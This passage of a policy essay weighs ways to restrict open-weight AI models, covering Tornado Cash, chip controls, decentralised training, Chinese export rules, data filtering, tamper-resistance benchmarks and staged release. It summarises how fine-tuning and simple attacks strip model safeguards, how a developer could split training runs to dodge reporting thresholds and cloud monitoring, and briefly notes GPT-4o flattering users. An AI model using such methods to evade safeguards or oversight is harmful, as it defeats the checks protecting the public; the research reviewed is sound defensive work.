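A regulator can often get around one of these gaps by instructing someone else, such as the company that hosts the model or sells the chips. Hu and Rong doubt that this will be enough for fully decentralised systems, and want constraints built into the networks' own software. For example, a computing market's software might reject any program that lacks a required proof. They compare such a constraint to the barrier down the middle of a motorway, which works whether or not drivers know the traffic laws. But someone has to write the constraint, and if the software is open, users who dislike the constraint can remove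 it from their own copies. A government that wanted such a constraint would have to instruct the network's developers and users, and the same four conditions would have to hold for them.

### Tornado Cash as a test case

The cryptocurrency-mixing program Tornado Cash is the best-documented case of a government trying to restrict software that nobody can switch off. It pools deposits from many people and pays them out to fresh accounts, so observers cannot match senders with recipients. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one co-founder, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering.

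Hu and Rong are right that imprisonment had "no causal purchase on the running code", which went on processing transactions and collecting fees. But that is little evidence of how many people used it. They also cite a study by Cristodaro and colleagues, which found that the sanctions sharply reduced the volume of transactions because intermediaries complied. Both sides of the debate over restriction can therefore cite the case, supporters because use fell and opponents because the program still runs.

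The later legal history is less encouraging for restriction. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because the sanctions law let it block property, and a program that nobody can own, alter or keep others from using is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That August a New York jury convicted another co-founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The government had found intermediaries who would obey it, but it lost the legal basis for instructing them. A legislature that wants to work through hosts and cloud companies should write that power into law explicitly.

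A mixer such as Tornado Cash hides money better when more people use it, so driving away honest users also makes it less useful to criminals. An open-weight model works equally well however many people use it, so the same fall in use would hinder the remaining users less. However, K3 needs a large server, while using Tornado Cash takes very little computing, so the companies that run the biggest models have more control over access than the intermediaries had over Tornado Cash.

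### Five kinds of restriction

The options differ mainly in whom they oblige to act. The table lists the condition most likely to fail for each.

| Restriction | Who must obey | Condition most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ban by country of origin | Businesses, hosts and agencies in the banning country | Detectability: users can rename a model |
| Licence for every release | Anyone who publishes weights | Identifiability: people with something to hide won't apply |
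| Gate above a danger threshold | The few developers of the strongest models | Jurisdiction: some of them are abroad |
| Chip and compute controls | Chipmakers, exporters and cloud companies | Detectability: buyers smuggle chips or rent them |
| Removal by hosts | Sites that distribute weights and companies that run models | Responsiveness: other copies remain |

The case for banning models by country of origin rests largely on a fear of dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. An early ban on Chinese models might spare American companies a similar replacement cost. It would also keep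 any hidden flaws in those models out of sensitive systems.

A ban of this kind would do much less about misuse. In late September and early October 2026 someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban would not have bound the attacker, though the committees present the episode as a warning to the United States. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and an American ban would not bind those hackers either.

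Even law-abiding companies would be hard to police, because a developer can adapt a Chinese model and sell the result under another name. Anysphere, for instance, built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi. A broad restriction would also disrupt many users, since the three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, as The Straits Times reported. The committees' narrower proposal, which covers federal systems, contractors and sensitive infrastructure, would avoid most of this disruption. It would also be easier to enforce, since a government can inspect what it buys. It would protect the systems it covers, but attackers could still get the models as easily as before.

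Requiring a licence for every release would address the supply, but the requirement would have to cover an enormous number of publishers. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). An agency that reviewed a hundred of them every working day would need about eighty years. It would spend nearly all of that time on harmless models, and anyone who had deliberately removed a model's safeguards would upload the copy without applying for a licence.

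A rule that models above a danger threshold must pass tests before release would cover only the strongest models. Few developers can train one, governments know who most of them are, and each has staff, premises and investors that a court can reach. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes this kind of restriction when he asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. It would stop a covered developer from publishing a dangerous model by mistake or in a hurry, but it would not stop a developer in a country without the rule, a thief who copies the weights, or anyone who adds dangerous abilities to a model that passed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that critics also fear large companies would use the tests to keep out competitors.

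The threshold is difficult to write. A draft that China's commerce and science ministries published on 16 October 2026 shows why. It would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that passes any one of three marks. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines them in turn:

- *At least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training.* No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the limit.
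- *At least two trillion parameters.* Four recent Chinese models qualify, K3 among them. But developers choose how large to make a model and can stay just below the line.
- *A place in the global top ten.* The ranking can concern overall performance, safety, training efficiency or even how often people use the model. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree.

The two criteria that a regulator can check on a specification sheet are rough guides to danger, and the flexible one could include a popular but harmless model. A test for dangerous abilities, like those described earlier, would work better, but it takes longer and requires the developer to hand over the model before publishing it.

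Chip and compute controls act earlier, before a model is trained. A developer cannot train the strongest models without enough advanced processors, which only a handful of companies make. Amodei argues that China cannot overtake American models without American chips. Estimates of training compute partly support him, since they show that Chinese laboratories had used far less than the leading American ones, though they had still produced K3. Gomes cites DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, which came close to the leading systems of the time despite the controls. Efficient training and distillation let a laboratory get more out of the chips it has.

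Buyers also get round the controls. By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors in about seven months, or some 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. The total smuggled is hard to estimate from one network, but the government itself licensed far more chips than that. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

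Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this, which the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Lawmakers were also trying to use the annual defence bill to permanently ban selling or renting the most advanced chips to China. Such controls cost American chipmakers sales and give Chinese companies more reason to develop their own processors. They also come too late for any model that is already public, because fine-tuning needs so little hardware.

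Removal by hosts is the only one of the five that acts on a published model. Hosts are identifiable, and an official can check a website in minutes. But copies remain elsewhere, so Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* judges that withdrawing a model after its release would have "no practical effect". That seems right for small models, which people can run on an ordinary computer with free programs such as Ollama, but it is too strong for the largest ones. Few people own a server that can run K3, so if every legitimate host dropped it, most of its users would lose it. Well-funded criminal groups and foreign governments would still have it. The burden would fall on businesses that had built products on the model and had to replace it at short notice.

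### Training without a data centre

Chip controls and thresholds both assume that training a powerful model takes a large cluster that someone owns. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two exceptions. In what the paper calls distributed training, one company spreads the work over several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. This changes little for a regulator, who can still contact the company. In decentralised training, many parties contribute processors and no central party coordinates them.

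The need for fast communication used to make this impractical. In a common training method, many processors each hold a copy of the model, train it on a different share of the data, and constantly merge their adjustments so that the copies stay alike. This requires very fast links inside one building. Newer algorithms let each copy train alone for much longer between merges, which cuts the traffic by a factor of up to 500 and makes ordinary internet connections fast enough. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, an earlier model from Prime Intellect with about 10 billion parameters, merged only once every 38 minutes. Covenant-72B's participants also merged infrequently, and trained a model seven times as large from scratch.

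Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by training an existing model further with reinforcement learning. Much of the work in this kind of training is having the model attempt problems repeatedly, and scattered machines can each do a share and send back the attempts. A contributor might submit fake work to collect a reward, so the network requires cryptographic proofs and checks them. In later tests INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, although Kryś and colleagues caution that the cause may be reinforcement-learning methods generally rather than decentralisation.

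A rule of thumb gives a rough idea of how far such projects are from the frontier. For every token of training text (a word or part of a word), each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its guess and about four when the algorithm works out the adjustment. The total is therefore:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Covenant-72B's developers trained its 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²), or 4.8 × 10²³, operations. The largest Chinese training runs used about 40 times as many. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B.

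Epoch AI has also estimated that decentralised runs grew about twentyfold a year after 2020, while the largest runs overall grew about fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. They probably won't continue, because the early projects were tiny and each further step needs many more owners of expensive processors to join. If decentralised runs grew only tenfold a year, the gap would take ten years to close.

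Decentralised training would reach a fixed threshold sooner. Covenant-72B used about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶ operations, so a decentralised run could pass that threshold in under two years if compute grew twentyfold a year, or in a little over three if it grew fivefold. The most advanced models would be using more compute by then, but models at the threshold would still pose whatever danger it was meant to mark. Governments can therefore expect chips to remain a chokepoint for the most advanced models for some years, but for a shorter time for models that reach a particular level of ability.

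Kryś and colleagues also expect the big companies to keep their lead, because those companies can adopt any technique that the decentralised projects invent. Their more immediate worry is that a developer might split one large run into several smaller ones, rent computing power for each from a different cloud company, and keep every part below the reporting threshold. Merging the parts infrequently makes this much easier. The cloud companies could look for suspicious traffic between the parts, but only if they shared information with one another, and a developer could disguise the pattern by merging at irregular intervals.

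Decentralised training also means that no single participant can halt a model that many have trained together, which Long (cited by both Kryś and colleagues and Hu and Rong) called the "No-Off Problem". When a machine drops out of such a network, the others reorganise, carry on, and pass the instructions to its replacement. As of mid-2025 no training network had become fully decentralised, so an authority could still approach an organiser such as Prime Intellect. Authorities can also intervene at data centres, which hold most of the specialised chips needed to run a finished model for large numbers of people, but they will lose that option if volunteers learn to run models at that scale across a network.

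### What a delay is worth

Every restriction described so far can be partly evaded, but its supporters can admit this and still defend it. Smugglers charge a premium, so even an evaded control makes training more expensive. Most businesses obey the law, so a banned model stays out of the products most people use. Only a few laboratories can train the strongest models, so a rule that binds most of them removes most of the likely sources. Above all, a release cannot be undone, so a government that delays one can still permit it next year if the fears prove groundless.

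An example with invented numbers shows when a delay is worthwhile. Five laboratories can build a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks. A new rule stops four of them from publishing the model's weights, but the fifth, which is abroad, publishes an equivalent model six months later. Criminals do $40 million of extra harm a month with such a model while it is public, and honest users lose $20 million a month in savings and useful work while it is not. Administering the rule costs $30 million. There is also a one-in-four chance that somebody steals the weights at the start and passes them to criminals, in which case the rule prevents no harm and honest users still go without the model.

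| Case | Expected harm averted | Cost to honest users | Cost of the scheme | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months' delay | $180 million | $120 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Six months' delay, which defenders use to fix flaws | $270 million | $120 million | $30 million | $120 million |
| One month's delay | $30 million | $20 million | $30 million | −$20 million |

In the middle row, software companies use a closed version of the model during the six-month delay to find and repair weaknesses. This lowers the criminals' takings by $10 million a month for the year after the release, which quadruples the value of the rule. Without the repairs, the rule gains $10 million for each month of delay and needs three months to recover its fixed cost. If the chance of theft were one in two, the rule would gain nothing per month, so no length of delay would recover that cost. A government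 that restricts a model should therefore put as much effort into securing the weights and using the delay to repair weaknesses as into the restriction.

The six-month figure is the most doubtful of these numbers. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had appeared five months earlier, and Anthropic had judged it too dangerous for general release. Keeping weights private therefore appears to have kept this level of capability from the public for about five months.

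An American rule on open releases would delay access only for the time between the first release it blocks and the first comparable one it cannot reach. Transpacifica observed in July that Chinese laboratories supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. A rule that bound only American developers would therefore have held back very little that was not already available from China. It would become useful later if American companies began to publish models ahead of Chinese companies.

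### Whether restriction moves the problem elsewhere

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions may shift risk instead of reducing it. When people lose access to open models and have no acceptable substitute, some turn to informal copies, others come to depend on foreign cloud companies, and others go to suppliers outside Western regulation. Authorities then see less of what is happening. Countries without large data centres suffer most, because a downloaded model is often the only advanced one they can run on their own machines.

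Gomes supports this with the chip-smuggling case and a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by Gartner, a market-research company. In the survey, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools that their employer prohibited. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that a restriction left total use unchanged or made it more dangerous. The survey counts organisations with at least one suspected offender, so a firm where one employee breaks the rule counts the same as a firm where everybody does. A test of the displacement argument would compare the harm before and after a restriction, including any harm that moved elsewhere. The nearest thing to such a test is the fall in Tornado Cash's volume, which suggests that many users stopped using the service when intermediaries turned them away, though some may have gone to other mixers.

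The claim about development abroad has better support. Zhipu produced what American government testers called the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, despite being on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. It had no need to relocate, because it was already in China. This is strong evidence that a restriction in one country will not contain a technology that another country is also developing. It is weaker evidence that restriction *caused* the development, since Chinese companies had commercial reasons to build such models anyway.

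Outside researchers find faults in open models that they could not find in closed ones. But close inspection does not always require publishing a model's weights. The British and American testers examined K3 before its weights were public. A restriction on release could allow universities similar access, but the developer or the state would decide who gets it.

Gomes's argument is also narrower than its title suggests. He expects that a government could monitor much more activity if it paired a restriction with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, and that mostly people who are actively avoiding oversight would still evade the restriction. Those people would include the most dangerous users, but a criminal who has to avoid every legitimate service is easier to notice than one among millions of ordinary downloaders.

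### Signs that China may limit its own releases

How much delay a Western restriction on release could achieve depends largely on Chinese policy. President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that China must encourage open source. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warns against reading too much into this statement, because the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Chinese policy routinely calls for both openness and control. Earlier in July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials had talked with companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

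Besides the licence for large models, the October draft that followed would prohibit the export of certain tools for writing malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure. The Commerce Ministry gave the risk of misuse as a reason, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But AI technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release, falls outside the controls, and "open-sourced technologies" may qualify for automatic approval, the law firm Akin explains in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Foreigners could also still use a restricted model through an app or a programming interface, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export. A company that keeps its weights private could therefore face tighter control over foreign deployment than one that publishes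 them.

It is unclear whether a developer would need permission before publishing weights for the first time. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, and the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. ChinaTalk also notes that the exception gives laboratories a reason to release large models before the rule becomes final, which would bring forward the releases that a restriction is meant to delay. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the draft as a proposal on 3 December.

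Companies have begun to change what they release. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before publishing it and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. In July, Transpacifica had named two signs of tightening: laboratories keeping their best models closed after years of publishing them, and open models with government-required limits. Something like each has now happened, but nobody has shown that Beijing ordered it, and Alibaba had already withheld a leading model in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

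The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft rule as showing that Beijing could stop the flow of open models out of China if it chose to. If the final rule requires a licence before a model is first published, the American and Chinese governments, which have power over nearly all of the strongest developers, will each be able to block a release, and they could set a joint threshold for doing so. If the final rule leaves publication unrestricted, Chinese developers will remain the largest source of open models that an American restriction doesn't stop.

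## Building safeguards into a model and releasing it in stages

None of the restrictions described so far would stop every open release, and most would leave the majority of open models legal. Governments can still require developers to make a model safer before publishing it. The usual objection is that this requirement would be ineffective, because anyone who downloads the weights can change them and remove the developer's safeguards.

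Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protection against tampering (changing a released model to weaken its safeguards or add harmful abilities) can only make the work laborious. Physical security has the same limit but is still useful. Banks buy safes that manufacturers rate by how many minutes they resist a burglar with good tools.

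*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, sorts potential attackers into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of a large laboratory. Once somebody more capable has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, the altered model can be copied without limit, and ordinary users need no skill to use it. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release.

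The value of a safeguard depends on how much it costs to remove for the first person who is able to do so and willing to share the result. If removal costs $100, some hobbyist will probably do it within days. If it costs $500,000 and requires a team of biologists, few groups can afford it, and a gang or foreign government that has spent the money has little reason to give the altered model away.

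### Why filters and refusals give little assurance

The filters that a host runs on questions and answers are separate from the model. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published similar filters for their open models. These help a business ensure that its customer-service agent responds appropriately, but someone who wants dangerous answers can run the model without them.

Refusal training changes a model's weights only shallowly. A model learns about viruses, for example, from an enormous body of text during pretraining, its main round of training. The developer then trains it far more briefly to decline dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that this later training usually leaves the underlying abilities intact and puts a thin "wrapper" over them. Academic researchers have repeatedly and quickly removed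 refusals from open models, and Anthropic weakened those of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 while the model kept most of its normal abilities, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

Harmless fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Tse and colleagues add that larger models have a wider gap between what they do with safeguards and what they can do without them. A regulator can therefore learn less about a large model from a good refusal score than about a small one.

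### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all the text and others on a filtered version.

The filter worked in two steps. A program first searched every document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This step cleared about 92% of the documents with very little computing. A small language model then read the rest and judged whether each was really about the dangerous topics. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training took. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and discarded every document flagged by the first, 8.4% of the documents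 in the main training set.

To test what the models had learned, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

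The filtered models did much worse on the dangerous topics and no worse on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, although it quickly disabled the other protections.

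Filtering failed when the researchers gave the models the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could look up what it had never learned. When the researchers added a second protection, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, the model failed even with the abstract. But no combination of protections worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

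O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the information, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. This is only partly convincing. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test on large models. If it is true, a model that knows no virology would be a worse research assistant even with full internet access, and filtering would still be of some use.

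The resistance is also modest in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands. The researchers have more hope that a scarcity of good data will hinder attackers. Their harmless stand-in documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. But nobody has established how good the data would have to be, so it is hard to say how much scarcity would hold an attacker back.

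Later work has improved on the basic method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps the harmless parts of a document. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use the discarded documents. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they take one step that adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the removed text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and measured how much medical text it took for each model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters.

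| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, starting at threefold for the model with 113 million parameters. Suppression slightly reduced the models' general ability, and reduced their ability in biology, the field closest to medicine, rather more. But two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's training text, so an attacker who had the data would need very little computing.

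In Glarou and Jaggi's study, plain filtering failed after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens, while in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* it withstood about 300 million. This is most likely because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their models predicted medical prose, and a model can probably get better at that just by picking up the vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested for particular facts. When Glarou and Jaggi tested their models on medical questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one at the end of the longest attack. A rule requiring safeguards to survive a stated amount of fine-tuning would therefore mean little unless it also specified the test.

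Filtering also works on some specialised biological models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at modelling viral proteins but no worse at modelling others, and the decline was generally greater in larger models.

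### Training a finished model to resist tampering

A developer that has already pretrained a model can't filter the training data without retraining it from scratch. Much research therefore concerns protections for finished models. In unlearning, the developer trains the model further to suppress what it knows about a topic. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks during safety training, hoping the safeguards will survive real ones.

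Researchers who propose methods for building safeguards into a model often report that the methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other teams attack the same methods, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning tends to hide knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on a handful of unrelated examples can break even leading methods. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching a model false facts about dangerous biology, but this did not reliably suppress the knowledge, and in many cases the models did better on the test of that knowledge afterwards.

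Part of the difficulty was that each team chose its own attacks and measures of success. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. They tampered with each model in nine ways. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, six involved training on harmful examples, and one interfered with the model's internal signals as it ran.

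For each pair of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, some models complied with any request but answered too poorly to be much use. A grader then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help).

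All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attacks. The unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. The most resistant hardened model had a worst score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the original. But hardening had cut its general test score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, so few people would choose to use it.

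Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published protections to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without damaging the model. Some did better against a much milder attack, a short fine-tuning run with only 2% harmful examples. One protection lowered one model's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered another's only to 0.41. A business that fine-tunes on carelessly collected data is in roughly this position, so these methods may be worth using against accidents even though they fail against determined attackers.

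TamperBench has so far tested only safeguards that make a model refuse, so its results are not evidence against data filtering. The grader also judges whether an answer is specific and convincing, but a convincing recipe may still fail in a laboratory.

### Which dangers filtering can reduce

Data filtering has worked best at removing knowledge of a whole technical field, such as dangerous biology, and less well at preventing harmful behaviour in general. Researchers who removed toxic and other harmful text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, and may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. A laboratory procedure, by contrast, depends on exact details that appear in a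 small share of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar distinction between broad domains of knowledge and narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues note that filtering has failed on some niche topics even within science.

Computer hacking is probably the hardest case, because finding a flaw to exploit it takes the same skill as finding it to fix it. A developer could remove malware tutorials from the training data, but a model that can find flaws in a large program doesn't need many tutorials. The developer couldn't remove all the programming material as well without ruining the product.

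GLM-5.3 also shows how hacking ability can arise after pretraining. Z.ai built it on the same pretrained model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, but expanded the later training on long programming tasks. The score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on a browser component, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The company said the model's hacking ability had improved faster than it expected. These are Z.ai's own figures, but they suggest that a filter on pretraining data would have missed much of the increase.

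Filtering worked well for biology in *Deep Ignorance*, but Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers found it ineffective in gpt-oss, a much larger model. One possible reason is that OpenAI filtered less thoroughly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues discarded about one document in twelve in their strictest version, and they note that no leading developer that mentions filtering has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

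Large models may also be able to piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless text. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether more capable models need heavier filtering. The protein models and the medical experiments are some evidence against this, since the larger models lost more from filtering, but none of those models had more than about 3 billion parameters. The tests also differed. O'Brien and colleagues asked short factual questions of models that had not been trained to follow instructions, while OpenAI's tests included questions that needed long answers about the stages of making a biological threat. A model that reasons well might do better on questions that need long answers, even with the same gaps in its knowledge.

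The difference in thoroughness deserves attention first, because OpenAI could easily resolve it by publishing what it removed. Settling the question of size would require training a large model twice, once on filtered text and once on everything, and attacking both versions in the same way.

### Releasing a model in stages

Because built-in safeguards are weak, what a developer learns before publishing the weights matters a great deal. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and can stop or turn back at any point before the last one. In April 2025, OpenAI was able to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

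| Stage | What it can reveal | What should halt the release | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The most that an altered copy can do | An altered copy passes the limit for dangerous ability | Attacks that the staff haven't thought of |
| Selected testers | Faults the developer missed, and the gain over older open models | Experts get serious harmful help, or defenders need time to fix flaws | What large numbers of people will try |
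| Hosted access | Common kinds of misuse and unexpected uses | Harmful use that only the host's filters and staff are holding back | What people will do when nobody is watching |
| Published weights | Which altered versions people share | Nothing can: hosts can remove copies, but nobody can recall them all | Most private use |

Hosted access is the only stage before publication that involves the general public, but it makes the model look safer than it is. A criminal who knows that the developer keeps records and will release the weights in two weeks has good reason to wait. The developer can learn somewhat more by letting customers fine-tune the model on its servers, where it can see what they try to train the model to do.

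Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the best-known recent example. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later, after what it described as safety evaluation and hardening, according to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners tested the model first, followed by wider hosted access and then the release of the weights. My Big Plunge reports that the model was available through Z.ai's coding products and API from the start, so the first stages may have been very short. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a Concordia researcher as saying that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights. Concordia later wrote its guide jointly with Z.ai,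 so neither is a disinterested judge of the release.

Z.ai said it had protected the model by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result fits what TamperBench found about refusals in general.

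The delay may still have helped defenders. Z.ai and Chinese security teams used its systems to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When the company announced the model, only 53 of these were public, and it was still notifying the affected projects about thousands of others. Two weeks is a short time to repair so much software. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders for much longer, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models became public, according to Fasano and colleagues. A developer that stages a release to protect software should therefore time the last stage by how quickly people are installing repairs.

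Tse and colleagues propose a way to decide how far a release should go. They sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after safeguards, counting what altered copies could do:

- *Green:* the developer publishes the weights, with documentation and a way for people to report problems.
- *Yellow:* the developer limits access to approved researchers or particular uses, or offers the model only as a hosted service while it considers publication.
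- *Red:* the developer suspends the release.

The guide recommends placing an open model in a stricter zone than a hosted model of the same ability, because a host's filters and account checks won't protect it after release. It would also let the limit depend on how well a society can withstand an attack. That is difficult to apply to published weights because they reach every country at once, and a model that is tolerable where hospitals have good computer security may not be tolerable where they don't. The guide also leaves developers to judge their own models, and a company that wants to publish will be tempted to place its model in the green zone.

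### What a regulator could require now

Developers have little commercial reason to do this work unprompted. Filtering and testing cost money, and most customers won't notice the difference. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded families of open models from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and one, gpt-oss, reported tests on altered copies. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. (Some developers may have done more than they wrote down.)

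For models near a dangerous level of ability, a regulator could reasonably ask for the following today:

1. *Tests on altered copies by outsiders.* The developer would give independent testers the weights before release and enough time to attack them. The gap between what inventors of safeguards report and what other teams find is a good reason not to rely on the developer's own results.
2. *Filtering for dangerous biology, with an account of it.* The account would state what the developer removed, how much, and how it measured the effect. The requirement has to reach developers before they begin pretraining, since they can't add filtering afterwards.
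3. *Stages with written conditions for stopping.* The developer would state in advance which findings would halt the release, so that it couldn't lower the bar once a launch date was near.
4. *New tests after major changes.* Tse and colleagues would repeat the relevant tests whenever a developer changes the training data, the later training, the model's tools or the way it releases the model. GLM-5.3 shows why, as its hacking scores rose sharply although the pretrained model underneath was the same.

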